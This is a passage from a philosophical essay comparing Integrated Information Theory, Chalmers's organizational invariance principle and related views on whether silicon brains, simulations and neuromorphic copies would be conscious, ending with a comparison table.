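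Defenders of IIT can reply that the twin can judge without experiencing anything, because judging, in the sense that affects what people say, is a function. Tononi and Koch separate behaviour from experience. They doubt that sleepwalkers experience anything, even while talking, and note that a motionless sleeper can dream vividly. These examples only partly support the reply, because the brains of sleepwalkers and dreamers work differently from waking brains, whereas the twin matches Tononi in every relevant function.

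Defenders can also say that nobody needs to detect Φ in order to know that they are conscious. We can know that we are in pain without knowing what our nerves are doing. On this view, Tononi's evidence is the experience itself, and his twin doesn't have that evidence even though he uses the same words. A dreamer who wrongly believes they are awake doesn't show that nobody can know they are awake.​

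Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, point out a problem with separating experience from function in this way. If integrated information makes almost no difference to what a system can do, it is unclear what experience is for or why it would have evolved. They recommend that proponents of IIT take people's access to their own experiences more seriously.

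The replies also work better for the twin than for Joe. Chalmers says that once all experience has gone, there is in a sense nobody left to be wrong. But Joe, who is halfway through the move to the processor, is still conscious, so IIT's defenders have to explain how he can be so mistaken. They could do this by showing that Chalmers's arguments fail for some independent reason.

### Vagueness and holism

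Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden disappearance and fading. Suppose experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain, and that it has to be brain activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern counts as brain activity. Similarly, if we gradually replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, it would for a time be unclear whether we still had a bronze of Aristotle, but we would never have a bronze of anyone else.

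On this account, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as seeing a faint pink. So there is no point at which someone is definitely conscious and wrong about what they are experiencing. Chalmers doubts that consciousness can have borderline cases, but Mogensen replies that consciousness evolved gradually, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be hard to believe.

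Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. If so, there must be some neuron whose replacement ends the experience. Mogensen compares this to rewriting a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks in fainter and fainter pencil. The socks are just as bright in the last readable sentence as in the first, and the next one can't be read. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might weaken without making the colours any duller, until it could no longer support an experience.

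Mogensen's account faces a difficulty if the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that handle vision. We might then expect Joe to hear the crowd but see nothing, and so to be badly wrong when he describes the uniforms. To avoid this, Mogensen needs a form of holism, on which parts of the brain's activity support experience only as parts of the whole pattern. On this view, the neurons for hearing can't produce an experience of sound by themselves. The whole pattern still includes visual information, so either that pattern counts as brain activity and Joe has the complete experience, or it doesn't and he has none, or the matter is indeterminate.

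Mogensen's reply helps biological theories but does little for IIT. Under IIT, it doesn't matter whether something counts as a brain, and every experience must be definite. IIT is also incompatible with the kind of holism that Mogensen needs. Although parts of a complex have no separate experiences, some of them can form a smaller complex when the larger one breaks up. The neurons for hearing might then have an experience without vision, which Mogensen wants to rule out. The pencil analogy doesn't help either, because IIT identifies the content of an experience with its physical cause-effect structure, so the structure can't weaken while the content stays the same.

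RPT's supporters can respond differently. Mogensen notes that if local feedback in the visual cortex is enough for experience, as Lamme thinks, people can have experiences that aren't available for them to judge or report. RPT's supporters therefore have independent grounds for doubting Chalmers's claim that attentive, rational people can generally tell what they are experiencing.

### Whether the person sees a change

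In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue that the dancing qualia argument rests on confusing a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person CarboBob when the original visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon copy is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one, but it doesn't follow that either sees the apple turn from red to blue.

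To notice the change, SiliBob would have to remember the apple looking red. But van Heuveln and colleagues argue that visual memory reuses some of the processes involved in seeing. SiliBob would use the silicon cortex to remember the apple as well as to see it, so he would remember it as always having looked blue.

They make the same point with a switch that instantly destroys Bob's whole brain and replaces it with a copy in the other material. The new brain would be in the same state even if the old one had never existed, so the earlier experience can't affect what SiliBob notices. They think we should say the same when the switch replaces only the visual cortex. They don't claim that SiliBob and CarboBob are two people, because they think any argument about how many people there are would assume an answer to the disputed question.

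This explains why Bob wouldn't notice, but Chalmers already agrees that he wouldn't. He objects that one attentive person's experience could not plausibly change so much without their noticing. Van Heuveln and colleagues would agree if there were clearly one person throughout, so they have to leave open whether there is. This is easier when the switch replaces the whole brain than when it replaces a tiny part of the visual cortex, which Chalmers suggests might be enough, since colour experience probably doesn't depend equally on every part of the brain.

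Any opponent of organizational invariance can use this objection, including a defender of IIT. If the silicon cortex dropped out of the complex, the person might lose visual memories along with visual experience and have nothing to compare. But the objection doesn't solve IIT's main problem. SiliBob can call his blue experience "red" without making a serious mistake, whereas someone who has lost all visual experience and says "I see a red apple" is wrong. The objection also doesn't affect the fading qualia argument, because the case of Joe doesn't involve a switch.

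### How reliable introspection is

Other critics accept that Joe is mistaken but deny that his mistake is especially implausible. People disagree about how much they experience at any moment. Some say their experience is full of detail, including the feeling of their shoes and everything at the edge of vision, while others say they experience only what they are attending to. If this is a real disagreement about similar experiences, many ordinary people are badly wrong about their own experience. People may overestimate how much they experience because asking whether they can feel their shoes makes them feel them, much as opening a refrigerator turns on the light.

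People also miss large changes. In some experiments on this "change blindness", participants fail to notice after a brief interruption that they are talking to a different person. This makes it less surprising that someone might miss a change of colour in Chalmers's thought experiment, especially since he designs the switch to give the rest of the brain no sign of it. If introspection relies on signals from the visual cortex to other areas, and those signals stay the same, we should expect the person not to notice the change.

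The comparison is limited because we can usually discover a change we missed by looking again or having someone point it out, and we can attend to our shoes, whereas nothing would ever let Joe discover his mistake. Even so, the examples weaken the general rule that Chalmers relies on, because they involve people whose reasoning is not obviously impaired.

Mogensen also reports an objection from Ned Block, who thinks we could reasonably say that something is wrong with Joe's introspection. Chalmers says Joe's mind is working properly because it works the same way as the original person's. Block replies that this begs the question. If Joe's experience has faded, the processes that once gave him accurate beliefs about it now give him false ones, even though they still perform the same functions. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to state and defend his assumption about introspection more clearly,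 but wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

Any opponent of the principle can use doubts about introspection, but IIT's defenders need them more than biological theorists do. A biological theorist can adopt Mogensen's account, on which nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and badly mistaken about their own experience. IIT implies that there could be such people, at least once neurons start sharing a processor, so its defenders have to argue that introspection can fail in this way.

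Performing the experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement. Chalmers points out that if someone installed the backup circuit in his head, he would report seeing a constant shade of red and become even more convinced that organization determines experience. But IIT also predicts that he would say this.

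## Whether causal-structure theories are functionalist

IIT and Chalmers's principle both tie experience to organization, but they disagree about a brain whose neurons share a processor. One natural explanation is that Chalmers is a functionalist and IIT's proponents are not, though writers who classify theories of consciousness disagree about where IIT belongs.

### Conflicting classifications

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Campero and colleagues use these levels to sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers, and they place IIT at the level of physical machinery. They also grade the objections by force, and they give IIT the highest grade because they take it to imply that a conscious digital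 computer is impossible, not just hard to build.

Chandaria and colleagues also start from Marr, but they divide the physical level into three, giving five levels in all: a system's behaviour, its computation, the causal structure of its physical parts, its self-maintenance as an organism, and its interaction with an environment. Each level leaves out some detail that the next one includes. IIT is their model case of the third, the "intrinsic causal-structure functional level". They count a level only if some serious theory locates consciousness there and the coarser level above it can't express what that theory relies on, and they don't claim that nature itself comes in five layers.

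These two classifications nearly agree about IIT. On both, IIT needs something that a description of the computation leaves out but a description of how the physical parts act on one another includes. The labels differ because Campero and colleagues ask what counts against computational functionalism, whereas Chandaria and colleagues use "functional" for any description of what a system or its parts do.

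Other classifications are harder to reconcile. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) call IIT's position on functionalism somewhat ambiguous. They conclude that the theory isn't functionalist, because it gives physical components a crucial role, but add that it allows consciousness in different kinds of system, including a silicon neuromorphic computer. Their reason conflates material with architecture, and a functionalist who cares about internal organization can agree that architecture matters.

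In *Consciousness and AI*, Butlin (2026) contrasts computational functionalism with biological naturalism, the view that consciousness needs a living substrate. He places IIT outside both because it relies on properties that are "neither computational nor distinctively biological". In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth defines functional organization to include a system's internal causal structure as well as its inputs and outputs. On that definition, IIT ties experience to functional organization.

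IIT's proponents deny that the theory is functionalist. They use the slogan "being is not doing" to mean that experience is something a system is, rather than a function it performs. This works well against anyone who identifies a function with a relation between inputs and outputs, but less well against someone who also counts what the parts do to one another, since cause-effect power is a power to do something.

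The boundary between the second and third of the five levels is also a problem. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate it with a four-unit network, which has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, and the 117-unit computer that simulates it, in which no complex has more than 6. But they add that the two systems match only in their input-output behaviour and follow different algorithms. If so, a computational functionalist can also say that the two differ in experience, and the example doesn't separate the levels. Separating them would take two machines that run the same algorithm on different causal structures. Whether the computer and the network are such a pair depends on whether we look only at the computer's four data registers or at the whole machine, and Chalmers and IIT's proponents disagree about which to look at.

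Chandaria and colleagues also describe a computational version of IIT, which nobody had proposed as a theory in its own right. It applies the idea of integration to the abstract machine that a computer runs, regardless of what the hardware is doing. On this version, a simulation of the four-unit network is as integrated as the network itself. The mathematics is therefore compatible with both a computational and a physical reading. IIT's conclusion about computers comes from a further claim about which things have cause-effect power of their own.

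### Reasons for calling IIT functionalist

IIT has most of the features that usually lead people to call a theory functionalist. According to IIT, what a system is made of doesn't matter as long as its units stay the same. A TPM, like a CSA, also describes how the parts of a system would affect one another in every possible state.

Negro (2022), in *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory*, describes a deeper reason. Many philosophers think that some properties concern how a thing is, apart from anything it would do. Shape and mass are the usual examples. According to Negro, IIT leaves no room for such properties, because it holds that to exist is to have causal powers and that a thing's essence is how it is disposed to affect other things and be affected by them. If that is right, experience can depend only on a system's causal powers. This goes further than Chalmers, who is sympathetic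 to the idea that matter has a nature that physics leaves out.

The philosopher Ignacio Cea has argued that IIT is unintentionally functionalist. On his reading, experience in IIT is a role property of the whole system. It depends on the parts but is also supposed to have causal powers beyond theirs, so he calls the view functionalist emergentism. He then raises the familiar difficulty that whatever fills a role produces the effects, and the property of having the role filled produces none. For example, a pill counts as a sleeping pill because it makes people sleep, but its chemistry causes the sleep.

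Many functionalists tolerate this difficulty. It is more serious for IIT, because the theory equates existence with causal power. If experience were a role property with no power of its own, it would not exist by IIT's standard. Cea recommends treating experiences as the things that fill the role. That might solve the problem, but IIT would then no longer be a functionalist theory, since the role alone would not be enough for experience.

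Negro tries to keep causal power in the whole by suggesting that the components' powers fuse and that consciousness is the constraint the resulting whole places on itself. It isn't clear that this gives the whole any effects beyond those of its units. IIT calculates everything from the units' transition probability matrix (TPM), so each unit in a complex behaves just as the TPM specifies for that unit. The whole has "more" power only in the sense that cutting connections would remove some. Cea's objection therefore remains open, but it applies to functionalism too, which is some evidence that IIT and functionalism are the same kind of theory.

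### Structures, outputs and silent units

The first argument against calling IIT functionalist is that it identifies an experience with the entire cause-effect structure of a complex, and treats the structure's effects outside the complex as irrelevant. A traditional functionalist, by contrast, picks out pain by its causes and effects.

Suppose we build the mutual pair, in which two switches copy each other, into a burglar alarm. A broken window triggers a sensor that sets both switches to 1. The sensor then stops signaling, and a siren sounds while the switches stay at 1. We build a second mutual pair into a kettle, where boiling water sets both switches to 1 and a light comes on. The first pair's role is to register an intruder, and the second's is to register hot water. IIT implies that the two pairs have the same experience, if they have any, because their switches constrain each other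 in the same way.

IIT leaves out a system's inputs and outputs, so it isn't functionalist in the sense in which pain is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes wincing. As a result, IIT treats more systems as alike than Chalmers's principle does. This is compatible with the principle, which doesn't say that two systems with different outputs must have different experiences.

Another objection is that units can contribute to Φ in IIT while doing nothing. When both switches in the mutual pair are at 0, they stay there, yet Φ is 4 ibits, just as it is when both are at 1. Suppose we cut the wires and fit springs that return each switch to 0 whatever the other one does. The switches still sit at 0, so their actual behaviour hasn't changed. But all four starting states now lead to the same state, so the effect information is 1 × log₂ 1 = 0 and Φ is also 0.

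By the same reasoning, IIT implies that silent neurons can contribute to an experience if they are able to fire, and that they stop contributing if a drug prevents them from firing. One might think a neuron performs no function while silent, so a functionalist should expect the drug to make no difference.

That is a mistake about functionalism, at least in Chalmers's version. The pair with the springs no longer implements the CSA of the mutual pair, because three of its four transitions are wrong. Maudlin's puzzle about idle parts is therefore a problem for both views. Campero and colleagues support the idea that only actual activity matters by citing the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that anaesthetics seem to work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. A drug that blocked only idle mechanisms and left experience unchanged would be better evidence, but anaesthetics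 aren't that selective. Campero and colleagues also note that a zero can carry information, in an artificial network as well as a brain. Chalmers and IIT's proponents are on the same side of this dispute.

### Exclusion

The exclusion rule is a better reason to deny that IIT is functionalist. Chalmers's principle applies to any system with the right organization, whatever else it has and whatever it belongs to. Under IIT, a set of parts with that organization can lack experience because some overlapping set has a higher φs.

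Suppose surgeons fit Anna's brain with thousands of artificial fibres, some bringing signals in and some taking signals out. On Monday the incoming signals come from a machine and the outgoing fibres lead nowhere. On Tuesday the surgeons connect both sets of fibres to Ben's brain, which happens to send the same signals the machine sent. Anna's neurons follow the same rules, go through the same states and exchange the same signals with the fibres on both days. Chalmers's principle implies that she also has the same experiences.

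IIT may imply something different. On Monday, the machine affects Anna but she doesn't affect the machine, so any set that contains both has a φs of zero. On Tuesday, influence runs in both directions. Say φs is 10 for Anna's brain on both days, 9 for Ben's, and 12 for the two brains together. The two brains are then one complex with one experience, and Anna no longer has an experience of her own. She still says she is enjoying her coffee, for the same internal reasons as on Monday.

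A defender of IIT could answer that systems with the same cause-effect structure always have the same experience, and that Anna's brain has no such structure on Tuesday because it isn't a complex. That is true on IIT's definitions, but it means that we can know everything about how Anna's neurons act on one another without knowing whether they have a cause-effect structure. The third level of the five-level scheme doesn't allow for this. Chandaria and colleagues say that a causal-structure functionalist might claim that if one of two systems with the same intrinsic causal structure is conscious, the other must be too, even if their surroundings differ. IIT doesn't support that claim, because of its exclusion postulate.

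A system's parts can also exclude the whole, as in the skull full of demons whose own brains might be complexes. On this view, the whole would then have no experience because of details that make no difference to how the demons affect one another.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch asked in 2019 whether this makes consciousness extrinsic. Philosophers usually call a property intrinsic if a thing could have it while alone in the universe. Being 90 metres tall is intrinsic, but being the tallest building in town is not. Similarly, having a φs of 10 looks intrinsic, while having the highest φs looks extrinsic. Yet IIT starts from the axiom that experience is intrinsic.

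IIT's proponents use "intrinsic" to mean that an experience exists for its subject and that a system has causal power over itself. Neither requires the system to be independent of its environment, so there is no contradiction. It is still surprising, though, that Anna's experience could end because of where a cable leads.

Mørch points out that other theories face a version of the same problem. The case of a brain with one neuron left out shows that it is hard to hold all at once that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems never overlap, and that more basic properties make a system conscious. IIT's exclusion rule prevents the overlap, but it means that consciousness is not intrinsic in the usual sense. Chalmers keeps consciousness intrinsic and has to accept overlapping minds.

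That has drawbacks too. Campero and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom in which someone gradually slides an insulator through every wire of a computer until there are two computers running the same program. If running the program is enough for an experience, there should now be two. But each half of each wire was already doing the same thing before the insulator went in. Either there were two experiences all along, or the insulator created the second one without changing how either half behaves. A rule like exclusion at least gives a principled way to count experiences.

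### Describing the surroundings as well

A defender of invariance could say that Monday and Tuesday do differ in organization, and that we miss the difference only because we leave Ben out of the description. This reply is reasonable, because IIT implies that if the smallest units of two complete situations have the same TPM and current state, the situations contain the same complexes with the same experiences.

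The description would have to include anything that Anna affects and that affects her in return, such as her body and the people she talks to. It could leave out the rest of the universe, including distant stars, which affect her but which she doesn't affect. The larger sets that include her body and other people probably have a low φs, since a conversation connects two brains much more weakly than either brain connects to itself, though nobody has calculated it.

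Exclusion compares units of every size, so two situations have to match down to their smallest units. A relay and a transistor contain different atoms in different arrangements, so a circuit of relays never matches a circuit of transistors at that level. The wider principle was meant to imply that some systems made of different materials have the same experience. It is true on IIT, but it doesn't have that implication there.

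To recover that result, we have to add that the relays and the transistors are the units of their own systems, and that no overlapping set has more integrated information than either circuit. Unit-level equivalence together with this condition on the surroundings is a real principle of invariance, and it doesn't mention material. But we can apply it only after carrying out IIT's search for units and complexes. Someone who doubts IIT can therefore use Chalmers's principle to argue about a silicon brain, but not this one.

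### How fine functionalism can go

A functionalist claim becomes weaker as its grain becomes finer, and eventually it has almost no content. At the grain of elementary particles, Chalmers's principle would imply only that exact physical duplicates have the same experiences, which nearly every opponent of functionalism would accept. Chandaria and colleagues observe that nobody defends the complete physical description as the right level, because nothing could then be left out and there would be no explanation.

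Several views lie between these extremes. Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose position Campero and colleagues call fine-grained functionalism, thinks a brain's activity includes much more than signals passing between neurons. He points to large-scale rhythms, including waves of charged particles in the fluid around the cells, so a copy that reproduced only the signals would be incomplete. Farisco and colleagues report his view that functional similarity is a matter of degree, which means a silicon copy can be like a brain in coarse respects and unlike it in finer ones.

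Chalmers can agree with part of this. If the waves affect what a person is able or disposed to do, they are already part of the organization his principle covers. The two views differ only if some waves affect experience without affecting behaviour, and evidence of that would be hard to find.

Rosa Cao reaches a similar position by looking at what neurons do. As Campero and colleagues explain, a neuron responds to many biochemical influences, in ways that vary across its surface and depend on its history. It also keeps changing its connections and how it releases transmitters. A replacement would have to do all of this. Cao argues that what a brain's parts can do depends on what they are made of, and that the limits on replacing them come from the laws of nature as well as from current technology. According to Farisco and colleagues, she thinks closely integrated functions constrain the physical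 structure more than functions that can be separated into simpler ones.

In the earlier heart example, a titanium pump can do what a heart does if a heart's only job is to move blood. But hearts also release hormones, grow, and repair themselves. The more of these jobs a replacement must do, the more it must resemble living muscle. This suggests that few things other than brains will ever satisfy the condition in Chalmers's principle, though it doesn't refute the principle. The argument depends on which jobs matter. A chip that doesn't clear away metabolic waste lacks one of a neuron's functions, but we would need a reason to think that function has anything to do with seeing red.

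Seth's biological naturalism is the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. He thinks brains may perform functions that no digital computer performs, such as those that depend on continuous electromagnetic fields or exact timing. He adds that some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, necessarily involve a particular material property. Chalmers, by contrast, uses digestion as an example of a property that a copy can lose while its organization stays the same. So when Seth says that a view makes consciousness depend on function, he may be counting properties like digestion, which Chalmers excludes from organization.

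Chandaria and colleagues distinguish two forms of Seth's view. In the weaker form, consciousness depends on the role of regulating the body by predicting its internal condition, and only living systems can in fact perform that role. In the stronger form, predicting and staying alive are so closely linked that there is no separate role for a machine to copy. The two forms give different answers about an imaginary machine that isn't alive but performs the whole role. A supporter of the weaker form should say that the machine would be conscious, and is therefore a functionalist. A supporter of the stronger form will say that such a machine is impossible.

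The same question is worth asking about other theories that seem to depend on material. Johnjoe McFadden thinks that consciousness requires the brain's electromagnetic field to integrate information. On his theory, a machine that integrated the same information differently would not be conscious, so the theory seems not to be functionalist. But we could redescribe the field by what it does, including combining the effects of many neurons and influencing their firing, and say that anything with those effects would suffice. Chandaria and colleagues concede that their scheme works equally well on either description. If every requirement about material can be restated as a requirement about the roles of smaller things, then calling a theory functionalist tells us very little.

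### Where organization gives out

Some differences would remain even under this redescription. Physics describes an electron by its mass and charge, and describes these by how they make electrons behave. Perhaps an electron also has a nature apart from anything it does, and perhaps experience depends on that nature. Two systems could then have all the same dispositions at every grain and still differ in experience.

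Campero and colleagues note that an objector could say this about carbon, and claim that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would feel nothing. They doubt that such a duplicate is possible, since in air it would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is a solid. The idea fits better with panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have mental properties. On a weaker form of the view, they have non-mental properties that produce consciousness in the right combination.

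Chalmers is sympathetic both to panpsychism and to organizational invariance. Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that the reasons for one undermine the reasons for the other. Suppose we replace someone's neurons with parts that interact in the same way but have a very different make-up. Invariance is false if the person's experience changes or disappears. But if the experience stays the same however different the parts are, the inner nature of matter seems to play no role in determining what the experience is like.

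A panpsychist could say that this inner nature determines only whether there is any experience, and something else determines which experience it is. Sebastián replies that this gives up the main attraction of panpsychism. Panpsychists want to explain how a world physically just like ours could seem to lack consciousness, without concluding that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. If the inner nature of matter doesn't determine which experiences there are, a similar puzzle arises about worlds physically like ours where people have different experiences.

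His other argument adapts Chalmers's switch. It describes a world with two kinds of basic particle that behave identically, only one of which can support experience. Marta's brain contains only that kind, and she has a terrible headache. Surgeons build an exact copy of her pain circuit from the other kind and install it with a switch. Each time they flip the switch, her headache stops or starts, and she notices nothing. If panpsychism is true, Sebastián argues, we can't tell whether our world is like Marta's. So panpsychists can't rely on Chalmers's arguments for invariance, which depend on such mistakes being implausible.

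Chalmers now puts less weight on the dancing qualia argument because the disruption of switching might explain a momentary error. Sebastián points out that the surgeons could leave the copy connected, and then Marta would be wrong about her headache the whole time.

The argument relies on a very high standard of evidence, under which an observation can't support a conclusion if it also fits a relevant possible world where the conclusion is false. It also assumes that Marta's world is relevant as soon as we take panpsychism seriously. A panpsychist could answer that a world with one kind of particle is simpler than a world with two indistinguishable kinds, and that we normally prefer the simpler hypothesis. Sebastián allows that panpsychism and invariance might both be true, but argues that nobody would have a good reason to believe both.

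Marta's case also separates IIT from the views critics sometimes group it with. The two pain circuits have the same TPM at every grain, so IIT implies that switching between them makes no difference. Negro mentions Mørch's sketch of a version of IIT in which causal powers rest on phenomenal properties, but he thinks combining IIT's ontology with panpsychism requires a substantial change to the theory. As it stands, IIT implies, as Chalmers's principle does, that nothing matters beyond how things affect one another.

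### A loose and a strict definition

Most of the conflicting labels come from two definitions of functionalism. On the loose definition, a theory is functionalist if it holds that experience depends on a pattern of causes and effects at some grain, whatever material carries the pattern. On the strict definition, the pattern must also be sufficient for experience wherever it occurs, regardless of what else the system contains or what larger system it belongs to. IIT meets only the loose definition, because of its exclusion postulate.

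RPT has no rule like exclusion, so if the right kind of physical feedback is enough for experience, it is enough even in a circuit that is part of a larger system. The architectural reading of RPT is therefore functionalist on both definitions. The algorithmic reading is too. The biological reading is functionalist only if the synaptic mechanism matters because of what it does. These classifications assume that RPT gives a sufficient condition for experience. If RPT applies only to creatures that already meet certain background conditions, whether it is functionalist depends on what those conditions are.

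In the table, the original is a conscious human brain, and the neuromorphic copy has a separate circuit for each neuron. For views that cover only some of the requirements for consciousness, the entries show whether the copy meets those requirements.

| View | What a copy must share | Unfolded copy | Simulation on an ordinary computer | Neuromorphic copy | Functionalist, loosely? | Functionalist, strictly? |
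|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output functionalism | Input-output equivalence | Conscious until it runs out of layers | Conscious | Conscious | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers's principle | Component equivalence, probably at the grain of neurons | Undecided | Conscious, if shared intermediaries are allowed | Conscious | Yes | Yes |
| IIT | Unit-level equivalence, with no overlapping set scoring higher | No experience as a whole | No experience as a whole | Possibly conscious | Yes | No |
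| RPT, algorithmic reading | Component equivalence between variables, on any hardware | Meets the requirement | Meets the requirement | Meets the requirement | Yes | Yes |
| RPT, architectural reading | Component equivalence between lasting physical parts | Fails | Depends on whether a processor can be part of the loop | Meets the requirement | Yes | Yes |
| RPT, biological reading | The synaptic mechanism, or at least its role | Fails | Fails, unless a simulated role counts | Fails, unless the role is enough and the chip performs it | Only if the role is enough | Only if the role is enough |
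| Fine-grained functionalism (Godfrey-Smith, Cao) | Component equivalence at a grain finer than neurons | Very unlikely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify | Qualifies only if it reproduces the finer processes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | The self-regulation of a living system | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious unless it is also alive | Weaker form only | Weaker form only |
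| Intrinsic natures | The inner nature of the matter as well as its organization | Organization doesn't settle it | Organization doesn't settle it | Organization doesn't settle it | No | No |
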